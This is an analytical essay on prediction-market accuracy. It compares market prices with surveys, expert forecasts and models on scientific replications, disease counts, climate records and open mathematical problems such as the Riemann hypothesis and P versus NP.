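People don't choose what to bet on at random. A close presidential race attracts large sums because the outcome is uncertain, and that uncertainty also makes its price likely to end up far from the outcome. Few people trade on a hopeless candidate in a safe state, yet the price of 1% is nearly perfect. Comparing the two could suggest that money makes prices less accurate. On scientific questions the comparison could suggest the opposite, since a question may attract little trading because it takes years of training to understand.

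Mancino and colleagues measured attention over a market's whole life but scored its price a week before the end, so their attention measure includes trading that came after that price. Their contract on an American strike on Iran by 28 February stood at 17% a week before it settled Yes. If traders rushed in when the strike came, the surprise both made the earlier price look inaccurate and raised the market's attention score, and the extra trading would have followed from the error rather than caused it.

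Volume is also an unreliable measure of how many people's opinions are behind a price. Polymarket's raw records list both sides of each trade, so adding them up doubles the total, and wash trading inflates it further. Even when the money is real, a deep market can depend heavily on the judgement of one person or very few people. In 2024 a French trader known as Théo held more than 20% of all Yes contracts on Trump winning, and his bet proved correct.

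Decker avoided some of this by looking at what people do with their winnings. Suppose two people take opposite sides on an election that the market puts at 50%. One also trades on the weather in New York and the other on basketball in Cleveland. The winner has more money to trade with, and tends to put it into the kinds of market they already trade. Luck in the election therefore decides whether the weather or the basketball market gets the extra money, regardless of how predictable either is. Decker also simulated other election results to work out how much each market would have received on average, and subtracted that amount.

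Extra money that arrived in this way didn't affect accuracy in the short run, because it didn't change prices. Other traders apparently took the opposite side at close to the old price. On Manifold, by contrast, Rasooly and Rozzi found that most of an arbitrary price change remained a week later. But they deliberately pushed prices in one direction, many of their markets had little trading, and Manifold sets prices by formula.

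Neither result shows what would happen if a contract on a disputed experiment grew from $9,000 to $900,000. The winners in Decker's data were already trading in the markets where they put their money, so they brought no new knowledge. A larger market might give a specialist a reason to spend a week on the question for the first time. Decker thinks it possible, even probable, that people invest in better forecasts when they expect a thicker market, but his method can't detect that effect.

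### The questions that never settle

Every study so far has scored only contracts that settled. This hardly matters for sport, because games end. On Kalshi, 98.6% of all contracts past their closing date had a definite Yes or No result, compared with 94.1% of political contracts. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* used a Polymarket dataset that contains only settled contracts.

Smaller studies leave out more markets. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* notes that its data omit markets that the exchange cancelled or removed, which would make Polymarket look better calibrated than it is if badly calibrated markets are more likely to be cancelled or removed. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* excludes markets that ended as N/A, lasted less than a week or had fewer than three traders. The last two filters removed about a third of the markets, including the most thinly traded ones.

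Missing contracts can matter more when there are more of them. Suppose 100 political contracts are priced at 60%, 94 of them settle, and 56 of those pay Yes. Whatever the truth about the other six, the true share of Yes is between 56% and 62%, so the price was about right. If 100 disputed scientific claims are also priced at 60%, but only 50 ever settle and 30 of those pay Yes, researchers would again find that 60% of the settled contracts paid out and call the market well calibrated, even though the true share for all 100 could be anything from 30% to 80%.

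Evidence is unlikely to be missing at random. In the earlier Covid-19 example, a contract was worth 33% although the two origins were equally likely, because proof of an animal origin was easier to find. A study of many such contracts would find that those priced at 33% paid out a third of the time. It would rate the prices as perfectly calibrated, even though they were 17 points too low as estimates of the probability that the claim was true.

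Contracts with distant deadlines cause a different error. Suppose 100 contracts on scientific breakthroughs before 2035 all stood at 30% at the start of 2025, and that this was exactly right. If the breakthroughs arrive at a steady pace, six will have happened by the end of 2026. Those six can settle Yes early, but none of the others can settle No until 2035. A dataset of settled contracts would then contain only the six that paid out, and the 30% price would seem far too low. Researchers can avoid this by including only contracts whose original deadline has passed, but that leaves out most long-dated contracts on science.

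A short deadline lets a contract settle in time to be included in the data, but it changes what the score measures. Suppose half of 100 disputed claims are true, and each has a contract that pays if experts accept the claim by the end of the year. Experts accept only two by then, both of them true. A trader who prices every contract at 2% is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.02, while a trader who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The first trader correctly predicted how slowly experts reach agreement, but gave true and false claims the same price, and 48 of the 50 true claims settled No.

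## How market prices compare with expert forecasts in science

A market's score means little without another forecast of the same events to compare it with. Experts are the obvious comparison, and Polymarket claims on its website that prediction markets are often more accurate than experts or polls, according to Scientific American. But an "expert forecast" may be one specialist's opinion, a survey of many specialists, a model that specialists built, or the work of generalists with training and a good record in forecasting, and a market could easily be more accurate than one of these and less accurate than another.

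### Hanson's idea futures

In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) argued that academics gain much more from being popular and telling a good story than from being right. As a remedy, Hanson proposed "idea futures", betting markets on disputed scientific questions. Newspapers and policymakers would treat the prices as the current consensus. Later researchers usually cite the journal version (1995).

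One of Hanson's examples is continental drift, which Alfred Wegener proposed in 1915 and geologists accepted only in the 1960s. With a market, Wegener could have offered to bet on the theory at a price of 20%. Opponents who called it impossible would have had to bet against it or leave the price at 20%.

The wait for payment would have ruined an ordinary market of this kind. If stakes earned nothing for 50 years and traders wanted 5% a year, the price of an impossible theory could stay as high as 91%. Hanson avoids this by letting traders stake shares or bonds, which keep earning a return, instead of cash.

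Hanson also proposed a solution for markets whose stakes are too small to pay a judge. Suppose a market holds $10, a judge costs $5, and the rules allow only 10% of the stakes to be spent on judging. The organiser gambles the $10 on a one-in-five chance of $50. If the gamble fails, every contract becomes worthless and no judge is needed. If it succeeds, 10% of the $50 covers the judge's $5 fee and the winners get the rest.

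Research funders could subsidise a market on a question instead of choosing whom to fund. In one of Hanson's stories, a laboratory spends $300,000 on measuring the mass of the neutrino, bets on its result before publishing, and makes $400,000. But the price moves only from 4% to 0.7%, and small moves earn traders little. Under Hanson's later LMSR, the liquidity parameter b would have to be about $33 million for the laboratory to earn that much. If the funder opened the market at a correct estimate of 5%, its expected loss could reach $6.5 million, more than 20 times the cost of the experiment.

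A prediction market also needs a way to decide which bets won. Almenberg, Kittlitz and Pfeiffer (2009) pointed out in *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science* that a single event can rarely settle a hypothesis, because scientists usually come to agree gradually. They suggested betting on the outcome of a particular experiment instead.

### Researchers who bet on replications

In November 2012 and October 2014, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, ran markets on 44 published psychology findings that other teams were about to retest in replication experiments. A Yes contract generally paid $1 if the replication found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. An effect counted as significant if its p-value was below 0.05, meaning that if there were no real effect,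 chance would produce a result at least that strong less than one time in 20.

The traders ranged from graduate students to professors, with 47 active in the first round and 45 in the second. Each received $100 to trade with, and nobody could bet on a replication they were running. The organisers used an LMSR market maker with b = $100. The markets were thin, with about $200 staked per finding, and one trader could move a price from 50% to 82% by spending their entire $100.

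Teams had finished 41 of the replications by the time the study appeared, and 16 had succeeded. If a price above 50% counts as a forecast of success, market prices were correct for 29 of the 41 (71%). The traders had also given estimates in a survey before trading began, and the average of those was correct for 23 of 40 (58%). Giving more weight to traders who said they knew the topic lowered this to 50%. A forecast of failure every time would have been correct for 61% of the replications, better than either version of the survey.

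The prices averaged 55%, but only 39% of the findings replicated. In a line fitted to the results, the probability of replication was about 17 percentage points below the price, at both high and low prices. With only 41 findings, the gap could have been due to chance, and Dreber and colleagues concluded that the prices were good estimates of the probability of replication. Later projects suggest that at least part of the gap was real.

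A 55% chance of replicating is also not quite a 55% chance of being true, because a replication can miss a real effect or find one by luck. If h is the chance that the hypothesis is true, the price should be

h × (chance of detecting a real effect) + (1 − h) × (chance of a false positive)

If a replication has a 92% chance of detecting a true effect and a 5% chance of a false positive, a market price of 55% implies a 57% probability (h) that the hypothesis is true, which matches the average that Dreber and colleagues report. Using the actual replication rate of 39% instead gives an h of 39%. Because the prices were too high, estimates based on them also overstate how much of the literature is true.

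Economists did less well. In *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics*, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016) ran markets on 18 experiments from two leading journals, again with an LMSR market maker. The 97 traders, mostly PhD students, postdocs and professors, each received 100 tokens worth 50 cents apiece. Uninvested tokens paid nothing, so even traders without a strong opinion had a reason to trade.

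All the final market prices and survey averages were above 50%, so both amounted to predicting that every finding would replicate. Eleven of the 18 did, which made the market and the survey each right 61% of the time. The survey was slightly better at ranking the findings, with a correlation of 0.52 with the outcomes compared with 0.30 for the market, but 18 findings are too few to conclude much from the difference.

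The best results came from 21 social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, gave 206 traders equal numbers of tokens at the same exchange rate and randomly split them into two groups. One group bet on whether each finding would replicate in a first round of data collection, while the other could also bet on success after a second round. In the second group, the market and the survey each correctly predicted 18 of the 21 final outcomes.

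Both groups had bet on the first round, where the opening price was 50% for everyone. The final prices averaged 57% in one group and 46% in the other. The groups consisted of similar researchers with the same information about the same experiments, so the 11-point difference probably arose because one group could bet on three outcomes instead of two.

### How much better was the market than the survey?

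*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined these three projects with Many Labs 2, which retested findings in psychology. The error in the table is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome, with each outcome counted as 0 or 100%.

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Average price | Market right | Survey right | Market error | Survey error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
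| Psychology, 2015 | 40 | 38% | 56% | 70% | 58% | 43 points | 49 points |
| Economics, 2016 | 18 | 61% | 75% | 61% | 61% | 41 points | 41 points |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 46% | 64% | 75% | 67% | 35 points | 39 points |
| *Nature* and *Science*, 2018 | 21 | 62% | 63% | 86% | 86% | 30 points | 35 points |
| All | 103 | 49% | 63% | 73% | 66% | 38 points | 42 points |

The market was right on 75 of the 103 findings and the survey on 68, a difference that chance could easily produce. The difference in their average errors is statistically significant, but that measure favours bold forecasts. If an event has a 60% chance, a forecaster who says 60% has an average error of 48 percentage points, while one who says 100% has an average error of 40.

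Market prices were further from 50% than the survey averages. Gordon and colleagues also made a more extreme forecast from the survey by using the share of people who thought a finding would probably replicate. Its error was 39 points, almost the same as the market's. Much of the market's apparent advantage may therefore come from how researchers averaged the survey answers, and less from anything traders learned by trading.

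Low prices were more reliable than high ones. Only three of the 31 findings priced below 50% replicated, whereas 25 of the other 72 failed to. Some of those failures may be false negatives, because the psychology and economics projects used samples that could miss a real but smaller effect. Trading also quickly brought most of what participants knew into the prices, with about 65% of the total reduction in error coming in the first hour.

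The original study's p-value is a much simpler way to forecast replication. Findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated about 74% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. By these figures, predicting success for the first group and failure for the second would have been right about 73% of the time, the same as the market. Market prices correlated more strongly with the outcomes (0.58 compared with 0.46), so they were a better measure of how doubtful a finding was. But traders could see the original p-values, so the two forecasts are not independent.

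### Later projects with researchers

Dreber and colleagues suggested using markets to choose which findings to replicate. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, tried this with 41 online experiments. They promised to replicate the 12 with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random from the rest. The random choices meant that any finding could be replicated, and the organisers raised the payments on those two to offset their low chance of selection.

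The 162 traders each received $50 in tokens. Ten of the 12 highest-priced findings replicated, compared with four of the 12 lowest-priced. Prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.51, and a survey of the same people at 0.48. The market's Brier score was 0.188 and the survey's 0.202, a difference that was not significant. Unlike average error, the Brier score doesn't reward unjustified boldness, so this comparison is fairer than the one for the earlier projects. Holzmeister and colleagues suggest that a simple survey, which takes less work to run, can be a practical alternative to a market for this purpose.

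Markets did worse on experiments that were not replications. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* describes a market in which 39 researchers traded on 22 new tests of whether established theories held in new settings. The tests were for a programme run by DARPA, an American defence research agency. Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) report in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* that both the market and a survey were right only half the time. With a replication, traders can at least judge the strength of the original result, but nobody had a comparable result for a new setting.

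More recent results are broadly similar. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, found that markets had some predictive power but that carrying out replications was "much more informative". SCORE, the largest project, involved 865 researchers and sampled 3,900 papers. The Population Association of America's summary, *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026), reports that about half of the attempted replications succeeded and that human experts forecast them reasonably accurately. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* reports a correlation of 0.935 between SCORE's market and survey forecasts, so neither is likely to have been much better than the other.

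These projects also give reason to doubt that knowing more about a topic makes people better forecasters. Being able to judge evidence may matter more. Holzmeister and colleagues found no significant link between how well people said they knew a study's topic and how accurate the forecasts for that study were. Marcoci and colleagues describe a survey about five mouse experiments in cancer research, none of which replicated. The respondents had published about 90 papers each on average, but they were right about statistical significance only 30% of the time. In another study, lay people who read short descriptions of psychology experiments were right 59% of the time, and 67% of the time when they also saw a summary of how strong the original evidence was.

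### Influenza and measles: a public market against models

Nobody selects the traders on a public exchange. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) compares Polymarket's prices on influenza with forecasts from FluSight, a project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Research groups send FluSight weekly forecasts, which it combines into a single forecast called an ensemble.

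The influenza contracts were bets on how many Americans per 100,000 would have been hospitalized with influenza by a given week of the 2025–26 season. Each contract covered a range of values, and one of them had to pay out. Dudley and Magdaleno converted the FluSight forecasts into the same ranges and compared them with 16 weekly markets between January and May 2026.

The market's mean Brier score was 0.154. (This version sums the squared errors over all the ranges, so it isn't comparable with scores for Yes-or-No questions.) Its mean log score was 0.243, which means it typically gave the correct range a probability of about 78%. Most FluSight groups did better. The market came between the 14th and 23rd percentile of the individual entries (the paper gives slightly different figures in different places), and the ensemble beat it on every score.

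A weak forecast can still be useful if it contains information the others lack. Borghesi, the prediction-market researcher, told Scientific American that these markets are most valuable when people treat them as "one signal among many". Dudley and Magdaleno tested this by mixing the market's probabilities with the ensemble's in every proportion. On the Brier and log scores, the best mixture gave the market no weight. On a third score, which gives credit for near misses, the best mixture was 18% market, but it improved the score by less than 1%.

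The measles contracts were on whether the total number of American cases would reach a given threshold by the end of a month. Measles has no equivalent of FluSight, so Dudley and Magdaleno compared the market with ARIMA, a standard statistical model that extrapolates from past case counts. ARIMA's log score was about 34% better than the market's, and it did better in every month they examined, from January to April 2026. Traders could see the same counts, read news reports and run any model they chose.

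Dudley and Magdaleno argue that the comparison, if anything, favoured the market. They scored the market on its own ranges and averaged its prices over each contract's whole life, including prices from after the FluSight groups had submitted their forecasts. But that average also includes early prices, and if a contract opened well before the FluSight deadline, its traders at first had less data than the modellers, which would work against the market. The study covers only one exchange and one influenza season, and consecutive weeks of the same season are not independent tests.

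The clearest sign of a fault in the market, which doesn't depend on this comparison, is that traders gave some probability to impossible outcomes. The running total of people admitted to hospital cannot fall, so once it reaches 40 per 100,000, any range below 40 is impossible. In the first influenza market, traders left nearly 8% of the probability on impossible ranges. That share was 2.5% a week later and about 1% in the two weeks after that.

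Anyone could have profited by buying No on those ranges with almost no risk. But even with enough buyers, and before fees, selling 1,000 contracts' worth of impossible outcomes would have made about $78 in the first market and $10 in the later ones, so traders had little reason to correct the later errors.

Dudley and Magdaleno attribute the poor forecasts to low trading volume and to traders who know less epidemiology than the groups behind FluSight. The average week drew $15,000 to $25,000 in trades, compared with about $3.7 billion for the 2024 presidential election. They add that disease contracts are new, settle quickly and concern a quantity instead of a yes-or-no outcome. Their data can't show which of these causes matters most.

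Short deadlines and numerical outcomes probably don't explain by themselves why the influenza market did worse than the FluSight ensemble. Kalshi's temperature contracts have both, yet Crosier found them more accurate than the best public forecast in most cities. Weather markets also attract far more money than influenza markets. FluSight's forecasts are public, so an influenza trader could have done well by copying the ensemble, but few people may have known about it or found the profit worth the trouble.

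Recruiting epidemiologists might improve the prices. Dudley and Magdaleno object that this would take people away from disease surveillance and would require public-health bodies to encourage gambling on illness. They think both effects are hard to justify when better forecasts already exist.

### Hantavirus, the hottest year and quantum computers

Scientific American compared three groups of contracts with what individual specialists thought, using prices from about 1 June 2026.

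| Event | Market price | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| WHO declares a hantavirus pandemic in 2026 | 5% (Polymarket), after a peak of 19% | Arumugaswami: chance of a global outbreak "very, very low" |
| WHO declares hantavirus an international emergency in 2026 | 7% (Kalshi) | None given |
| 2026 is the hottest year on record | 34% (Polymarket), 32% (Kalshi) | Hausfather: 28% |
| 2026 is the second hottest | 60% (Polymarket) | Hausfather: 67% |
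| Quantum computer derives a Bitcoin key by the end of 2026 | 3% (Polymarket) | Aaronson: the market's dates are probably too early |
| The same by the end of 2027 | 16% (Polymarket) | Aaronson: the same |

The 5% market price for a hantavirus pandemic is compatible with Arumugaswami's view. With seven months left and no interest on stakes, traders who want a return of 5% a year would leave the price at 5% even if they thought the chance was only about 2%. The wait could not have justified the 19% price in early May, because it would have kept the price of even an impossible event at only about 3%. Someone who bought No at 81 cents at the peak could have sold it for about 95 cents by June, a profit of 17% in less than a month.

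Kalshi's 7% is consistent with Polymarket's 5% because the WHO can declare an international emergency over an outbreak that never becomes a pandemic, as it did for mpox. A newspaper would have to check which event the contract covers before reporting either price as "the chance of a hantavirus pandemic."

The hottest-year contracts are the only ones in the table listed with a specialist's estimate, and their prices were close to it. A No contract on Polymarket cost 66 cents and was worth 72 cents to a trader who trusted Hausfather's estimate of 28%, an expected return of about 9% over seven months. The wait for payment can account for only about two cents of the six-cent gap. Hausfather's estimate came from a projection based on Copernicus climate data, so this case compares the market with a specialist's model as well as with a specialist.

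The two forecasts are the same for most purposes, and this year's temperature will barely help decide which was better. If the true chance each year were 28%, it would take about 360 years, on average, to build up evidence of 20 to 1 in favour of a forecaster who always said 28% over one who always said 34%.

Nobody can score the quantum comparison this way, because neither Aaronson nor Martindale gave a probability. The two prices imply a 13% chance that the feat first happens in 2027. Spreading the chance evenly over the 30 years Martindale mentioned would give 2027 about 3%. But Martindale did not say every year was equally likely, and part of the market's figure reflects the wait for payment. Aaronson's objection is some evidence that the price was too high, but it is only one person's judgement.

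### Pooled forecasts without a market

The best-known test of a market against pooled forecasts like those on Metaculus is *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, a 2017 study by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to either trade in a market or state probabilities on questions about 261 geopolitical events. Both groups competed for rankings rather than cash profits.

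Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of forecasters' stated probabilities. But forecasts from people working in teams were more accurate than market prices when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then adjusted the result to correct for bias. The teams' advantage was largest in the early stages of long-running questions, when traders have the least reason to tie up their stakes.

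The adjustment often makes the average more extreme. Suppose an event starts at even odds and two people each have a separate piece of evidence that would raise the chance to 70%. The average of their answers is 70%, but the two pieces of evidence together justify 84%. One common formula replaces the average p with

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

which turns 70% into 84% when a is 2. If the two people had read the same article, 70% would already be right and the adjustment would make it worse. The replication surveys would need a different correction, because their averages were already about 12 points too high.

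Evidence from science is more mixed than evidence from geopolitics. Marcoci and colleagues asked groups to judge claims from early COVID-19 papers that had not been peer reviewed. Group members gave estimates, discussed them and then revised them. Of the claims that other teams later tested by replication, groups of beginners judged 69% correctly, and groups with more experience of such judgements 61%. The figures were 69% for a market and 72% for the average of a survey.

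None of the methods did much better than predicting success every time, and the experienced groups did worse. Always predicting success would have been right 66% of the time, because 19 of the 29 replications with large enough samples found a significant effect in the original direction. The difference in accuracy between the market and the survey amounts to one claim of the 29.

Trained generalist forecasters are harder to compare with markets on scientific questions because most of their forecasting record is in politics and economics. The superforecasters on ForecastBench did not clearly beat the market. Trained generalists were also among the traders in the markets on LK-99, a claimed room-temperature superconductor, so the price already reflected some of their judgement.

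### Informed traders, subsidy and quick settlement

The replication markets had three advantages over most public contracts on science: the traders were researchers who could judge the original papers, the organisers paid for the stakes and the market maker's losses, and the outcome was usually known within months. For the 44 psychology findings, the stakes and the maximum subsidy came to about $280 per finding. That is far less than traders had spent on any of the FrontierMath contracts by June, so a market doesn't need much money if someone invites qualified traders and funds their stakes.

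None of these advantages is enough alone. The influenza contracts settled quickly but had few expert traders. Researchers traded in the DARPA market but did no better than chance because they knew too little about how the new experiments would turn out. A market also doesn't always need to recruit specialists, since the prices of the hottest-year contracts were close to Hausfather's estimate without such recruiting.

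The projects also differ in too many other ways to show how much each advantage contributes. Marcoci and colleagues compared beginners with experienced people, but in discussion groups instead of markets. The two groups of traders in the 2018 replication project differed only in which outcomes they could bet on. Organisers could separate the effects with an experiment that none of these projects ran. They would open markets on the same set of replications to psychologists and to ordinary Polymarket users, with and without a subsidised market maker, and pay some traders after a month and others after two years.

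## Prices on open mathematical problems: the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP

Traders in a replication market can look up how often similar findings have replicated. Traders betting on a famous mathematical problem have no such record to consult, because the problem may have gone unsolved for a century and will be solved at most once.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how the number of primes up to n compares with the number expected if each whole number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. If the hypothesis is true, the two numbers never differ by much more than the square root of n.

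P versus NP concerns problems such as finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking such a group is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying every group of 300, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

### What people expected before the Riemann proof

Prices on Manifold look more hopeful at first than the Metaculus forecast for a Riemann proof, which moved from the 2040s in July 2026 to about 2035 by mid-November. CoinRithm, a site that tracks prediction markets, listed these in mid-June:

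| Manifold question | Chance | Traders | Points traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI resolves the Riemann hypothesis before 2035 | 41.9% | 85 | 22,300 |
| Someone solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 | 13% | 23 | 7,000 |
| Someone solves a Millennium Prize problem before 2028 | 42% | 23 | 5,000 |

These forecasts were closer to Metaculus's than they look. Suppose the daily chance of a proof stays constant until one arrives. A forecast date of 2045 then implies about a 2% chance of a proof in the second half of 2026, and a 41.9% chance before 2035 implies about a 3% chance between mid-June and 20 November. The 13% covered all six unsolved Millennium Prize problems, and would result if each had a chance of just over 2%. Manifold's traders and Metaculus's users apparently held much the same view, and both thought a proof in 2026 very unlikely.

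Some Manifold prices were based on very little trading. In its market on who would prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2028, "No proof" stood at 75% after 16 people had traded 282 points. By the time 20 people had traded 363 points, it was at 86%. Every new user gets 1,000 points, so one newcomer could have traded more than everyone else combined.

Manifold's market *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* had 38 traders, 4,700 points of trading and a price of 3% in March 2026. One commenter put the chance for the year below 1 in 100,000 but didn't think it was worth tying up points to bet on that. The market has to settle No because another AI company, Anthropic, published a valid proof first, in 2026. Any study of forecasting accuracy will count the 3% as an excellent forecast and the commenter's number as a better one. But the commenter's reasoning was badly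 wrong, unless they thought Anthropic was thousands of times more likely to succeed than OpenAI.

Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude also considered a proof unlikely, giving it a 0.05% chance over 40 days and calling anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Even the Metaculus date of 2035 implies a chance of about 0.9% over 40 days, assuming a constant daily rate. Claude later identified its biggest mistake as not treating the question as evidence, since someone who asks about so short a period may well have heard something about a proof.

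### Did mathematicians do better?

Until recently, specialists had little reason to expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis soon. In 2024, Quanta Magazine reported in *‘Sensational’ Proof Delivers New Insights Into Prime Numbers* that mathematicians had "no idea how to prove" it.

In March 2025 the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu bet Daniel Litt, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, that by 2030 AI would be able to write papers worthy of the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top journals, without human help. Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt staked $750, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. Those stakes favour Litt only if the chance of AI succeeding is below 25%, so Besiroglu in effect bought a Yes contract at 25 cents.

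Litt conceded in August 2026, less than 18 months into a bet meant to last almost five years. No AI paper had met the terms, but OpenAI had just announced solutions to ten open problems, and Litt expected a good enough paper very soon. Litt was also the judge, so the early settlement depended on his willingness to rule against himself.

Litt explains that he had expected AI to do mathematics in a more human way, and had assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Instead, the models did excellent work on a narrow range of problems, and their enormous knowledge made up for skills they still lacked. Litt's extensive knowledge of number theory did not help him avoid this mistake about AI.

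Bill Gasarch, who writes Computational Complexity with Fortnow, has scored his own forecasts for the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, and in 2016 he expected one by 2026. Gasarch (2026) recalls in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that in January 2026 he expected to wait another 10 to 20 years. OpenAI released a proof that October. Gasarch calls the last forecast literally right, since the proof arrived by 2046, "but wrong really". A market on whether a proof would arrive by 2046 would still have paid him.

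By the autumn, the public evidence pointed to faster progress. In August Anthropic had announced that Claude, asked to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, had failed but had proved something new about the Riemann zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns. Alpöge was one of the two company mathematicians who examined that result. OpenAI released a large batch of proofs, including the one for Unique Games, on 6 October. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, called it "surely one of the biggest days in mathematical history". AI then proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that has most of the same consequences for number theory.

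At dinner on 19 November, someone asked Aaronson whether an AI proof of the full Riemann hypothesis was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more, and pointed to the weaker version. He described the exchange the next day, after Alpöge's announcement, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). According to Alpöge's timeline, which Mowshowitz summarises, the work had produced a proof of an even more general statement on 16 November, so a few people at Anthropic had known about it for three days by the time of the dinner.

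Mathematicians who gave dates did no better than Metaculus or Manifold. Aaronson read the evidence well, but "don't be sure" can't be scored because it isn't a probability. A reader of his blog appeared to do better, with a penny bet that somebody would settle the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2027. But that reader reported the bet after winning it, and readers who had lost similar bets had no reason to report theirs.

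### What one surprise can show about a forecast

The proof alone does not show that Manifold's traders were wrong in June. How much it counts against a forecast depends on how low a probability the forecast gave and on the alternative forecast used for comparison.

This one proof is strong evidence against Claude's forecast of 0.05% (1 in 2,000) but fairly weak evidence against the 3% (about 1 in 33) implied by Manifold's price. If someone had thought there was a 10% chance that the right figure was 5% rather than Claude's 0.05%, the proof would raise that chance to 92%, because it was 100 times as likely under the higher figure. If the same person had also thought there was a 10% chance that the right figure was 10% rather than Manifold's 3%, the proof would raise that chance only to 27%.

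People also tend to collect the forecasts that failed, and nobody publishes a list of the famous problems that AI did not solve in November. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, offers a partial answer. He says that for three decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI, so it was not picked afterwards from a long list.

Litt, Gasarch and the Metaculus forecasters all expected events to happen later than they did. That makes it more likely that forecasters systematically predicted dates that were too late. But all of them underestimated how quickly AI was improving, so their errors are closer to one mistake than to several independent ones. The errors also don't show how much earlier the next forecast should be, and someone determined not to be surprised again could easily predict too early a date.

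### How the P versus NP price rose

In the week of the Riemann proof, Kalshi's price for a solution to P versus NP before 2028 was about 5%.

On 23 November, Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI published its own later the same day. VP versus VNP is a counterpart of P versus NP for calculations that use only addition and multiplication. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, theorists had considered it a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. He also thought the new arguments avoided the "natural proofs barrier", which rules out a broad class of methods for proving that P ≠ NP.

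The next day OpenAI released a proof that the time needed to multiply two n × n grids of numbers grows roughly as n^(9/4), and that no method can do better. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that the second half of the result surprised him more than the first. He had never expected proving such a limit to be much easier than proving that P ≠ NP. Both tasks require ruling out every possible fast method, including those nobody has thought of.

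Rumours were spreading at the same time. On 23 November Raw Story described alarm on social media that AI would solve P versus NP next. Two days later Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain", based on several sources he considered reliable, that AI companies were withholding at least one major result in cryptography, though he was much less sure what it was. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported that by 28 November the speed of the published discoveries had led many people to suspect that the companies had achieved far more in private.

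A secret result in cryptography wouldn't necessarily settle the Kalshi contracts, because a fast way to break one widely used cipher could exist even if P ≠ NP. Such a result would still suggest that the companies' unreleased models were stronger than their published work.

By about 25 November, the price for a solution before 2028 had passed 50%. The price for a solution before 2027, which was then 37 days away, was 16%.

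### Belief about the answer and belief about the date

None of this changed Aaronson's view much. He had been 97% confident that P ≠ NP, dropped to 95% when AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and rose to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP proofs. That last step raised the odds from 19:1 to 24:1, which implies that he considered the new proofs about 1.3 times as likely if P ≠ NP as if P = NP.

Over roughly the same period, the odds on Kalshi rose nineteenfold, from 1:19 to about 1:1. The two are compatible, because news can bring a proof much closer without changing which answer people expect.

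Prediction markets are not well suited to measuring what traders believe about the answer to an open problem, because a trader who is right may never receive a payout. In the comments on Manifold's *Does P = NP?*, a trader who was sure that P ≠ NP but expected no proof in their lifetime called the question "a poor match for prediction markets".

Aaronson was much vaguer about the date. On 24 November he wondered whether a proof that P ≠ NP would come the next day, the next month or in a year, and answered "Who the hell knows?" A day later he wrote that, for the first time, he felt in his bones that such a proof was not far off.

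Fortnow agrees with him about the answer but not about when a proof will come. On 3 December, after all the new proofs, he wrote that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". He thinks theorists have no good way to show that every efficient algorithm must fail. He compared using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together on reaching the moon.

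A reader objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematical research in a few months. If so, Fortnow is in effect confident that human mathematicians would have failed for centuries. The reader cited the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres. Proving it meant ruling out every possible arrangement, which must once have looked hopeless, but mathematicians eventually did it.

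The matrix multiplication result supports the reader's side better, because there AI did rule out every faster method. This makes Fortnow's argument weaker than it would have been in September. But that proof and the proofs that VP ≠ VNP deal with calculations built from arithmetic, whereas a proof that P ≠ NP has to cover anything a computer can do. Nobody knows how much harder that makes it, and this uncertainty accounts for most of the disagreement about the date.

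### Do the prices fit together?

The assumption of a constant daily chance also provides a check on two prices for the same event. If a contract with t days left has a price of p, one with T days left should have a price of

1 − (1 − p)^(T/t)

On 25 November, 37 days remained before 2027 and 402 before 2028. If the daily probability is constant, a 16% chance by the earlier deadline implies a chance of 1 − 0.84^(402/37), or 85%, by the later one. The actual price for the later deadline was a little over 50%. Under the same assumption, a 50% chance by the later deadline implies only about 6% by the earlier one.

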